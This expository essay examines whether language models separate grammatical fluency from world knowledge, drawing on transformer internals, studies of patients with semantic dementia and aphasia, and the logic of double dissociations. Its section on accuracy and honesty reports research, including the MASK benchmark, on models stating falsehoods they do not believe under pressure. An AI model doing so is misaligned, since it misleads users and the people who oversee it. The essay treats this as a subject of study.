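# Separating linguistic fluency from world knowledge in language models

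## Fluency, world knowledge and the parts of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around a language model and write by adding one fragment at a time. The expected next word is "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "Paris" after "France, whose capital,". Both prompts are test items in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle.

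Predicting "are" and predicting "Paris" are similar tasks for a language model, which takes in text and outputs a word in both cases, but a person needs different knowledge for each. "Are" follows from the English rule that a verb agrees with its subject, and anyone who knows the rule can apply it to keys they have never seen. No rule of English produces "Paris", since "France, whose capital, Lyon" is just as grammatical, though false. Neurologists see a similar contrast in patients, some of whom speak fluently while losing their knowledge of the world, while others lose language but keep that knowledge. Researchers can find out whether the same machinery inside a language model produces both "are" and "Paris" only by examining the model's internals.

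### Formal and functional competence

The usual terms for this contrast come from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024), which divides the ability to use language into two competences. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of language right. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which takes abilities not specific to language. Each has four subdomains, shown here with examples from the paper or from the tasks of Hanna and colleagues.

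| Competence | Subdomain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Phonology | "Blick" could be an English word, "bnick" could not |
| Formal | Morphology (word formation) | One "trult", two "trults" |
| Formal | Syntax | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" |
| Formal | Lexical semantics (word meaning) | "Roses are a type of" → "flower" |
| Functional | Formal reasoning | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" → any number above 42 |
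| Functional | World knowledge | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |
| Functional | Situation modelling | Alice and Bob go to the store; Alice gives a bottle of water to → "Bob" |
| Functional | Social reasoning | X moves an object while Y is away; where does Y think it is? |

Formal competence produces fluency, meaning well-formed, natural text, whether or not it is true. World knowledge, meaning facts and common sense about things outside language, is one of the four subdomains of functional competence. Formal reasoning, despite its name, is another. An experiment that separates grammar from arithmetic has therefore not separated grammar from world knowledge.

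The roses item is hard to classify. Hanna and colleagues count it as word meaning, and therefore formal, but that roses are flowers also looks like a fact about roses. Mahowald and colleagues recognized this difficulty and drew the line according to whether the knowledge needs language at all. They count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to understand pictures, as functional. This criterion is workable for people because an examiner can test them with pictures instead of words, but a model that takes in only text can't be tested that way.

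They insisted on the distinction because people had been making two bad inferences. One was that a fluent speaker must be able to think, which had already misled users of Eliza, a simple dialogue program of the 1960s. Critics of language models made the converse mistake and took failures of reasoning or fact as proof that the models were poor models of language. Training records give some support for scoring the two competences separately. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through its training and reports that it passed 80% on BLiMP, a benchmark covering 67 grammatical phenomena, within 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. On stories about false beliefs, like the one in the last row of the table, the model needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance. A grammar score is therefore a poor substitute for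 a functional one. The lag is weak evidence for separate machinery, though, since a single mechanism would also learn easy things before hard ones.

Some linguists rejected the scheme. In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) replied to an early version of Mahowald and colleagues' paper that models had not mastered form either. The ChatGPT of early 2023 missed agreement errors of the keys-and-cabinet kind and defended its verdicts with explanations no speaker would give. That chatbot has long since been replaced, but another of their objections has held up better. They wrote that even if language and thought use different mechanisms in the adult brain, the two did not necessarily develop separately. This matters for language models because a sentence like "France, whose capital, Paris, lies on the Seine" teaches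 a model about both relative clauses and France in the same training step. Mahowald and colleagues grant that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

### The proposal of separate modules

On Mahowald and colleagues' reading of the evidence, the human brain keeps language processing apart from reasoning and knowledge. They speculated that a model might need a similar division to use language as people do. (Hanna and colleagues take no side, but note that neuroscientists dispute this picture of the brain.) The division could come about in two ways. With architectural modularity, engineers build it in, for instance by pairing a language model with a separate memory, calculator or planner. Ivanova, in the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning*, described OpenAI's plug-ins, which connect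 a GPT model to outside programs, as very similar to what the group had suggested. With emergent modularity, specialised parts develop during training, perhaps encouraged by the model's design. The group conceded that a system without modules could in theory behave just as well.

The model failures that motivated the proposal are now in the past. In 2024 it could cite GPT-3, which managed two-digit addition but had trouble with three digits, and GPT-4, which still made mistakes on larger numbers. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking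 programs.

Language models have also improved at ordinary reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 46 tasks, and average scores ranged from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language. The study kept only tasks that the models could mostly do, which narrows the gap somewhat. None of the tasks tests recall of facts such as capitals.

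The 2024 paper identified four problems with how models handled facts: they stated falsehoods, gave different answers when a question was reworded, lacked common sense that people seldom write down, and were hard to update. Even the models that Hanna and colleagues studied, which are tiny by current standards at 2 to 8 billion parameters, can easily name the capital of France. The updating problem is different because it concerns where a model's facts are, not how many it has. A person can learn of a new president from one sentence, but to change that fact inside a model, engineers have to find it among the parameters, alter it along with its consequences (the old president is now a former president), and leave everything else unchanged. Storing facts in a separate part of the model would make this much simpler.

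Better performance does not show whether such a compartment exists. Hanna and colleagues set out two possibilities before running their experiments. If grammar and facts shared mechanisms, engineers might have to build the separation to get its benefits. If the two were already separate in models that still got facts wrong, separation was not enough to prevent the errors. The same reasoning applies to today's stronger models, which may have improved because separate modules formed during training, or may have improved without them.

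### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which repeat the same few kinds of parts many times. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This starting vector, called the embedding, reflects only the token and its position. For example, "cabinet" has the same embedding in "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet".

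The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from a vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. There is one stream for each token position, and after $L$ layers it contains

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right),$$

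where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a_c^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of attention head number $c$ in layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of that layer's feed-forward part. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by adding the negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at position $i$ reads the streams $x_j$ at that position and all earlier ones and adds

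$$W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

to its own. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the information comes from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head picks up there and in what form it writes it down. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate matters.

A standard feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). It maps the position's vector to a larger set of units called neurons, typically four for each number in the vector. A threshold-like function suppresses weakly activated neurons, and the layer adds the remaining neurons' output back to the stream. Many researchers think these layers store facts.

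After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and starts again. Experimenters often read the probabilities directly instead of picking a token. For the keys prompt, Hanna and colleagues subtract the probability of singular verbs from that of plural verbs.

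In "The keys on the cabinet", the model predicts the next word at "cabinet", a singular noun. The plural noun is three positions back, and only an attention head can bring that information forward. In "France, whose capital," the model predicts the next word at a comma, whose embedding contains no information about France. Some head therefore has to bring the country forward before a feed-forward layer at that position can contribute "Paris". Since the fact also requires attention heads, we can rule out, before any experiment, a strict division with grammar in the heads and facts in the feed-forward layers.

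Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. Such a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. It would complete "The keys on the cabinet" with whatever usually follows "cabinet". Yet it could still learn that "Obama" follows "Barack". A person who completed the name would seem to know something about an American president, but the model has learned only which word tends to come next, and an observer could not tell the difference from the output alone.

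Nobody assigns grammar to one component of a language model and facts to another, and all components share the same residual stream. The stream has limited space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe superposition, the leading account of how models work within this limit, which they treat as a working hypothesis. On this account, a model represents far more features than it has neurons by letting their codes overlap, so one neuron may help represent dozens or hundreds of features. If this is right, grammar and facts could be distinct in a model and still share many neurons.

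A lesion, or ablation, disables part of a model to see which abilities suffer. Each component adds one term to a sum, so an experimenter can delete or replace a single term and run the rest of the model unchanged. If the model then fails to complete "France, whose capital," that component contributed to the answer. If the model still completes "The keys on the cabinet" correctly, the damage was at least selective.

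### Accuracy and honesty

Interest in separating knowledge from text production comes partly from a worry about honesty. A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it represents as true. Suppose training has left a model representing Lyon as the capital of France. Answering "Lyon" would be honest but inaccurate, while answering "Paris" because the user clearly wants to hear it would be accurate but dishonest. Another model might represent Paris as the capital but answer "Lyon" under pressure. A test that compares answers with an encyclopedia would give both "Lyon" answers the same mark, even though only the first is honest.

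*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test to tell such cases apart. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its belief. It scores accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, a slight departure from the definition above. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models are old now and the correlation may have changed, but the result still shows that knowing more does not by itself make a model more honest.

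The difficult part is determining what the model believes. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided it also answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that represents Paris as the capital of France should send a traveller there when asked the way to the capital. The definition is sensible, but the neutral answer comes from the same text generation as the pressured one, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would pass as honest but misinformed. If researchers could read facts directly from parts of the model, they could compare those facts with the text it generates. Such an independent reading is harder to get when knowledge and generation use the same parts of the model. Even a clean separation would only let researchers check for lies, since the language component could still retrieve "Paris"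 and write "Lyon".

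## What patients show about losing language or losing knowledge

The proposal to give language models separate modules for language and knowledge rests partly on patients who have lost one or the other. The clearest cases of lost knowledge are patients with semantic dementia, a progressive disease that wastes the front of both temporal lobes. Elizabeth Warrington described a series of such patients in 1975. Snowden and colleagues later defined the syndrome, as Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) recount in *What we mean when we say semantic*.

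### Fluent speech, eroding concepts

In *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases*, all nineteen patients spoke fluently, with syntax and pronunciation preserved. All of them also used wrong words that were related in meaning to the right ones, but none made errors in the sounds of words. One patient in *Semantic dementia*, a clinical overview, was asked "What do we call a small seat without a back" and answered "a table". Other patients call a harp an "instrument". Weder, Aziz and colleagues (2007), in *Frontotemporal Dementias*, add that patients tend to fall back on words like "thing" and "that".

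The resulting speech is well formed but rather empty. According to the review *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders*, patients produce about as many words as healthy people, but with fewer nouns, more pronouns and less information. They also speak more slowly and make false starts. *Spared speech fluency is associated with increased functional connectivity*, a study of 32 patients, reports a raised articulation rate, which is compatible with slower speech because articulation rate excludes pauses. Patients stop to search for words but have no trouble saying them. The same study found stronger connections than normal between two speech regions, so some of this fluency may come from compensation and not just from preserved function.

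People with semantic dementia lose knowledge of things as well as words. In the Pyramids and Palm Trees test, the examiner shows a picture of a pyramid, for example, and asks whether a picture of a palm tree or a fir goes with it. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) lists fifteen patients' scores on the picture version, which range from 49 out of 52 down to 26, the score expected from guessing. Perception, reasoning and memory for recent events stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease.

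The diagnostic criteria that Rogers and colleagues used require relatively preserved syntax, so a patient who had lost both grammar and concepts would not have entered the sample. The preserved grammar in these group studies is therefore not a finding, but the patients do show that a person can lose conceptual knowledge while keeping relatively intact grammar.

Patients also lose knowledge in a regular order. They remember familiar things longer than rare ones, so a patient may still name a book but not an accordion. They also remember typical members of a category longer than atypical ones (a horse longer than a buffalo), and keep general knowledge longer than specific knowledge. A patient may know that a robin is a bird long after losing the word "robin", or know that a camel has a mouth but not that it has a hump.

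Rogers and colleagues explain this order with a "hub" in the anterior temporal lobes, which represents similar things by similar patterns of activity. If disease blurs the pattern for "robin", it still resembles the patterns for other birds, so the patient can say "bird". But it no longer differs enough from the patterns for sparrows and wrens for the patient to say "robin". Similarly, patients can remember a camel's mouth using any nearby pattern, because nearly every animal has a mouth, but remembering the hump requires the camel's exact pattern. Rare items are harder to remember because their patterns were less distinct even before the disease.

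Atypical things are usually also unfamiliar, so the effects of typicality and familiarity are hard to separate. The group assembled a battery of 86 items, including sets of three that were equally familiar but differed in how typical they were. Healthy people named the atypical items better, while patients with semantic dementia named the typical ones better. Typicality therefore matters in this disease even when familiarity is equal.

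### Knowledge without grammar

Global aphasia is a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, usually after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., aged 68 and 70. S.A. had a vascular lesion that resulted from an infection 22 years earlier, and P.R. had had one for more than 14 years. Both men had damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, the inferior parietal lobe and the superior temporal lobe, which together cover most of the areas that respond to language in healthy people.

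| Task | Guessing | S.A. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud | – | 0/60 | 0/60 |
| Understanding spoken reversible sentences | 50/100 | 49/100 | 38/100 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical | 20/40 | 26/40 | 21/40 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 16.5/66 | 60/66 | 61/66 |
| Pyramids and Palm Trees, pictures only | 26/52 | 50/52 | 47/52 |
| Matching sentences to drawings of events | 50% | 60.8% | 46.4% |
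| Judging whether drawn events are plausible | 50% | 91.0% | 84.6% |

In a reversible sentence, such as "the man kills the lion", the listener needs the grammar to know who killed whom. Neither patient could reliably work this out, even in short active sentences.

The last two rows show the results of the main experiment. An artist drew pairs of events that differed only in who did what to whom: a cop arresting a criminal, and a criminal arresting a cop. In one task the men saw a drawing and pressed a button to say whether the event was plausible. In the other they saw the same drawing with a sentence under it and said whether the two matched. Healthy people of the same age scored 95.7% on plausibility and 98.3% on matching. To judge plausibility, a person has to work out the roles in the drawing and know how arrests normally go. S.A. and P.R. could mostly do that, but they failed when they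 had to work out the same roles from a sentence. P.R.'s plausibility score was still three standard deviations below the healthy average, which Ivanova and colleagues understate as "slightly below". His shortfall on the sentence task was much larger, with a score at chance.

The group also scanned 21 healthy adults doing the plausibility task. Their language areas responded more when they judged the meaning of a drawing than when they judged which way it was moving. Two men could do the task with most of these areas destroyed, so the scans alone would have wrongly suggested that the task requires them. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that healthy people use the language areas as an extra source of evidence, since "is arresting" follows "cop" more often than it follows "criminal". Losing that source could account for the men's slightly lower scores.

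This evidence comes from only two patients, whose brains had years to reorganise. The authors think reorganisation is an unlikely explanation, because healthy people seldom put pictures into words unless a task calls for it. They add that even a reorganised brain would show that tissue outside the usual language areas can do the task. That is right, but it doesn't show that this tissue does the task in everyone. The tests also covered only a particular kind of knowledge. Nobody tested S.A. or P.R. on facts such as the capital of France, and it is hard to see how an examiner could do so without language.

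### Knowledge that patients cannot control

Patients with semantic aphasia do badly on tests of meaning with both words and pictures, yet their concepts appear to be intact. This complicates the two accounts so far, which treat knowledge as something a patient has or lacks. These patients have had a stroke on the left side of the brain, in the frontal lobe or around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. *Divergent effects of healthy ageing on semantic knowledge and control* (Hoffman, 2018) gives examples of their errors. They can see that a necklace goes with an earring but not that it goes with trousers. Asked for the word closest in meaning to "major", they may choose "minor" over "important", because "minor" comes to mind more strongly.

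The missing ability is semantic control, which means recalling the knowledge a situation requires and holding back the rest. A cook looking for a lemon needs to recall its colour, and a minute later its flavour. According to Rogers and colleagues, semantic dementia damages the hub that represents concepts, while semantic aphasia damages the frontal and parietal system that directs activity through it.

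The study compared the fifteen patients with semantic dementia with ten who had semantic aphasia and twelve healthy people. Not everyone could do every task, and some of the naming comparisons used five patients per group. The two patient groups performed similarly on several tasks. When they sorted pictures into narrow categories such as land, air and water animals, both groups placed 91% of typical items correctly. For atypical items, patients with semantic dementia placed 64% correctly and those with semantic aphasia 69%, compared with 98% for healthy people. A clinician therefore can't tell which kind of damage a patient has from a low score on a test of meaning alone.

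Listing words was more informative. Participants had a minute to name as many animals, vehicles, birds or boats as they could, or words beginning with F, A or S. Patients with semantic dementia were more impaired on categories than on letters, as one would expect if they were losing the concepts themselves. Patients with semantic aphasia did badly on both. The two groups differed even more in their errors. Only 5% of the items that patients with semantic dementia listed for categories were wrong or repeated, close to the 3% for healthy people. For patients with semantic aphasia, the figure was 35% for broad categories and 44% for narrow ones. One patient, asked for birds, said "parrot, monkey, koala, cat, dog".

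Rogers and colleagues argue that semantic aphasia is more than poor concentration combined with poor speech. The fluent and non-fluent patients in their sample behaved alike, and people with frontal dementia can have serious problems of planning and attention and still do well on most tests of meaning. Hoffman provides some evidence from healthy people that knowledge and control are separate abilities. On a 96-item synonym test, young adults tended to make mistakes on the items that patients with semantic dementia found hard, and older adults on the items that patients with semantic aphasia found hard. Young people know fewer words, and older people seem to have more difficulty choosing among the many they know.

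The clinical labels overlap, however. Two of the ten patients with semantic aphasia also met the definition of global aphasia, and they failed tests of meaning with pictures as well as words. S.A. and P.R., whose damage spared the use of knowledge, are therefore not typical of global aphasia.

### Signs of lost storage and failed access

Clinicians call a deficit a storage failure when the patient has lost the knowledge, and an access failure when the patient still has it but cannot retrieve it. They distinguish the two by three signs, which Rogers and colleagues summarise largely from earlier studies.

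The most intuitive sign of lost knowledge is consistent failure across tests. A patient who has lost the concept of a camel should fail every test that requires it, whether the examiner asks for a name, a matching picture or a category. Patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items from test to test, while patients with semantic aphasia may fail on an item in one test and succeed on it in another.

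Cues are the most direct test of whether knowledge is lost or only hard to retrieve, since a hint can only help to retrieve something that is still there. Examiners often give the beginning of the word. *The semantic storage loss score* has patients name pictures, gives them the first two sounds of each name they missed, and records the proportion of those names they then recover. A low proportion suggests lost storage. Patients with semantic aphasia improve markedly with correct cues and get worse with misleading ones, while cues of either kind make little difference in semantic dementia. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* notes that a cue would also fail if the person had never learned the word.

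Familiarity is a less dependable way to tell lost knowledge from a retrieval problem. Decay is expected to spare familiar knowledge, whereas a retrieval problem should affect common and rare items alike. In an earlier study, the same patients with semantic aphasia named about a third of the pictures whether the things were familiar or not, and patients with semantic dementia did much better with familiar ones. But when Rogers and colleagues asked for specific names, such as "cheddar" and "brie" instead of "cheese", familiarity helped both groups to a similar degree. Their explanation is that everyday words such as "bird" have many uses, which compete with one another and cancel out the advantage of being common, while "cheddar" has few uses and so keeps that advantage. This is plausible, but the theory does not specify the size of either of these opposing effects, a limitation the group largely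 concedes.

The same patient can also show both kinds of failure. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who repeatedly failed on certain items, as storage loss predicts. The researchers then flashed photographs of items the patients still knew, for either 300 or 20 milliseconds. The patients named far fewer at 20 milliseconds, and their scores dropped more than those of a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. The groups differed much less when reading words aloud at the same speeds, so weak eyesight is an unlikely cause. The patients apparently had trouble reaching even the knowledge they had kept.

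Rogers and colleagues have a more basic reservation about the distinction between storage and access. It dates from a time when psychologists compared the mind to a digital computer, where a file is separate from the program that fetches it. In a network, the same connections both hold knowledge and retrieve it. Rogers and colleagues still keep something like the distinction, because damage to the hub and damage to the control system have different effects. The same difficulty arises for language models, whose facts are stored in the same weights that compute the answer.

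### Where word meaning belongs

Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings as part of formal competence, alongside grammar and sound, but the patients' impairments separate word meaning from form in a narrower sense (sounds, endings, word order). Patients with semantic dementia lose word meanings along with concepts but keep grammar and pronunciation. S.A. and P.R. lost grammar but kept a good deal of word meaning. They could match words to pictures, and they picked out synonyms well above chance, although with many errors.

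This makes a patient with semantic dementia a poor model of "language intact, knowledge gone". Half of an adult's vocabulary consists of labels for things, and someone who no longer knows what an accordion is has also lost a word of English. This does not show that word meanings and concepts are the same thing. As Reilly and colleagues point out, words do not map neatly onto concepts, and in semantic dementia the understanding of language suffers much more than the recognition of objects or the use of tools.

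Linguistic form is also partly impaired. In the Brazilian study, 79% of patients had surface dysgraphia, meaning they spelled irregular words as they sound, and almost half made the same kind of error in reading. A person who reads "pint" to rhyme with "mint" is applying the rules of English correctly but has lost the exception. Such exceptions seem to depend on knowing what words mean, or at least on brain tissue close to the tissue that supports meaning.

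### The dispute over a language network

Ivanova and Evelina Fedorenko, who worked together on the study of S.A. and P.R., also helped write the 2024 paper that proposed separate modules for language models. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argue that a set of frontal and temporal areas on the left side of the brain forms one tightly connected network that handles language in any form, spoken or written, and does little else. This view is contested.

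Researchers find this network with a localiser. A person in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words such as "BIZBY" and "ACWORRILY", and the researchers pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. They then test whether anything else activates those areas. According to Ivanova and colleagues, mental arithmetic, music and computer code do not.

Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, object that this relies too heavily on one kind of scan and treats the network as a single block. They agree that the back of the temporal lobe may be its most critical part. Recordings from inside the skull, reported in *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure are resolved earliest in posterior temporal cortex* (Murphy, Rollo and colleagues, 2024), support that emphasis. Fedorenko and her co-authors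 responded in *Reply to ‘The language network is topographically diverse’* (2024). *The internal architecture of language*, a page by Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, holds that every part of the network is sensitive to syntax and none is a hub. In support, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax* cites studies of aphasia in which damage to any part of the network caused similar trouble with syntax. That evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because a series of specialised parts that depend on one another would also fail if any one were damaged.

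Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, go further and call the idea of a single language network a misconception. They point to structures deep in the brain, such as the thalamus, where strokes often cause difficulty with words and their meanings. Some of this disagreement is about what to count as language, so both sides could accept the same brain scans and still disagree. Forkel and Hagoort include the step from hearing "It is cold in here" to closing the window, which draws on understanding other people's intentions. Fedorenko and colleagues would attribute that step to a different network that works with the language areas.

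The charge of circularity is more serious. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, argue that researchers define the language network by its response to language and then test whether those same regions are selective for language. But the localiser guarantees only that the regions respond more to sentences than to nonsense. It leaves open how they respond to arithmetic, and in Ivanova and colleagues' own experiment they did respond to the meaning of pictures. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* avoids the problem by first identifying a candidate network from regions whose activity rose and fell together. Only afterwards did it find that this network responded to meaningful sentences while its neighbours barely did. This does not answer Drijvers and colleagues' further objection that averaging hides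 activity elsewhere in the brain.

The results from S.A. and P.R. hold no matter who is right about how widely the brain distributes language. Both men had lost enough language to fail at simple sentences, but they could still tell a plausible arrest from an implausible one.

### Confabulation and unawareness

Confabulation is a fluent false report made without intent to deceive. Neurologists know it best from amnesia. In Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by vitamin deficiency, a patient who has spent weeks in hospital may sincerely describe going to work yesterday. By the definitions used for language models, such a patient is honest but inaccurate. People also call chatbots' fluent falsehoods confabulation, but the term fits only when the model does not represent the truth.

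The tests by Rogers and colleagues show little sign of constant confabulation in semantic dementia, even though patients speak fluently and have lost factual knowledge. When patients with milder disease could not name a picture, they often gave no answer, or one that was true but too general, such as "dog" for a dalmatian. Staying silent is easier when naming pictures than in conversation, and the patient who called a stool a table gave a wrong answer. Still, missing knowledge and fluent speech are evidently not enough to make a person invent things. Many accounts of confabulation also include a failure to check what comes to mind before saying it.

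Weder and colleagues write that people with semantic dementia are often unaware of their difficulties with comprehension. One plausible reason is that they would need some of the missing knowledge to notice the gap. To be troubled by not understanding "accordion", a person has to sense that there is something to understand. Examiners therefore cannot find the deficit by asking patients whether they understand a word, and instead have to ask them to choose the picture that matches it.

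## What a double dissociation proves

Semantic dementia destroys knowledge but mostly spares grammar, while brain damage had the opposite effect in S.A. and P.R. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation, and have long treated it as their best evidence that two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

The modern rule dates from a 1955 review by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. He knew that damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight, and he asked how to show that this part of the brain serves vision in particular. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that normal results on touch in the same patients would not have satisfied him, because sight might be more vulnerable than touch to damage in one shared place. Teuber therefore also wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but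 not with sight.

Any single dissociation has the same weakness. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of a person with a bad knee who walks normally but cannot run. Walking also uses the knee but strains it less.

A second patient can rule out an explanation that fits the first. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so H.M. had lost the later stage and kept the earlier one. Elizabeth Warrington then examined K.F., who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Her colleague Tim Shallice told her this was theoretically impossible. K.F.'s short-term memory was badly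 impaired, yet new information still reached long-term memory, so there had to be another route.

### One resource for both abilities

Suppose a language model has a single resource $R$, say the fraction of its neurons that still work, and uses it for everything. Its factual accuracy equals $R$. Grammar is less demanding, so its grammatical accuracy is the smaller of 1 and $2R$.

| Resource left ($R$) | Grammar | Facts |
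|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |

Destroying half the model's neurons leaves its grammar perfect and halves its factual score. On these two tests the model looks like a patient with semantic dementia, even though it has no separate systems for grammar and facts. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. If a study reports only one lesion, which spares grammar but not facts, its result could always be an artefact of this kind.

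No lesion can produce the opposite result in this model, and the reason does not depend on the particular numbers. Let $g(R)$ be the grammar score and $f(R)$ the factual score, and assume only that neither score falls when $R$ rises. Lesion A leaves the resource at $R_A$ and lesion B leaves it at $R_B$. Now suppose that grammar is better after lesion A:

$$g(R_A) > g(R_B).$$

Then $R_A$ must be larger than $R_B$, because an equal or smaller resource could not have given a higher score. But if $R_A$ is larger, it follows that

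$$f(R_A) \ge f(R_B),$$

so factual recall cannot be better after lesion B. If researchers do find better grammar after A and better recall after B, the two abilities do not depend on one shared resource of this kind.

Whether a double dissociation rules out a shared resource depends on which scores are compared. Imagine a model in which grammar and factual accuracy both depend on one resource, and $R$ is the fraction of it left after a lesion. Grammar is perfect as long as $R$ is at least 0.5 and fails completely once $R$ drops to 0.4, while factual accuracy equals $R$. A lesion that leaves $R$ at 0.75 gives scores of 100% on grammar and 75% on facts. One that leaves $R$ at 0.3 gives 0% on grammar and 30% on facts. The first lesion seems to have hurt mainly facts and the second mainly grammar, yet a single resource produced both results. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*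 (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) draws similar curves for two imaginary patients with 75% and 30% of their capacity left. In this example, the second lesion leaves lower scores on both tests. To rule out a shared resource, each lesion has to leave a better score than the other on one of the tests, a pattern called a crossover.

The clinical cases do seem to show a crossover dissociation. On the picture version of Pyramids and Palm Trees, S.A. outscored all fifteen patients with semantic dementia whose results the earlier study listed, but his grammar was plainly worse than theirs.

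A crossover does not require either ability to be perfect or absent, so it is useful in research on unconscious perception, where it is hard to prove that a person saw nothing. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) cites experiments in which a briefly flashed shape influenced people's reactions more from one condition to the next, while people became worse at identifying the shape. If more awareness always raises both measures, awareness alone cannot explain that result.

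### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Ruling out one shared resource is a long way from proving that there are two modules, one for each ability. A model might have two resources and use both for everything, but in different proportions. Davies describes this possibility in words, and the earlier example is easy to extend. Let both resources range from 0 to 1, and let

$$g = \min(R_1,\, 2R_2), \qquad f = \min(2R_1,\, R_2).$$

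Halving $R_1$ halves the grammar score and leaves the fact score perfect. Halving $R_2$ does the reverse. This is a complete crossover, but neither resource is specific to grammar or to facts, since destroying either one entirely would reduce both scores to zero.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) uses two examples to argue that a double dissociation need not imply separate systems. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other's event because the two grips press on different parts of the hand. An observer who saw only the flying javelins and shots might conclude that people have two throwing systems, but nearly the whole body takes part in both events. Similarly, one person can be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people do not have separate digestive systems for the two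 foods.

In these examples the specialised part can be tiny compared with what the two tasks share. Engineers who want to replace a language model's facts without disturbing its grammar need to know how much the two share, and a crossover alone does not measure that.

The best-known demonstration in an artificial network is Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). Some patients with reading disorders have more trouble with abstract words, and a few have more trouble with concrete ones. Patient P.W. read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while patient C.A.V. read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Plaut trained a small network to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, then lesioned it. Each meaning was a pattern across 98 features. For every word, connections from the letters produced a rough version of the pattern, and a loop of "clean-up"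 units then refined it over several steps.

Concrete words had more features than abstract words, and the same features tended to occur together, so the loop learned to correct a rough concrete pattern very effectively. It was less able to correct abstract words, which depended more on a good first version. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections leading from the letters, the first version got worse, and the loop corrected concrete words better than abstract ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the loop hurt concrete words more, because they had relied on it.

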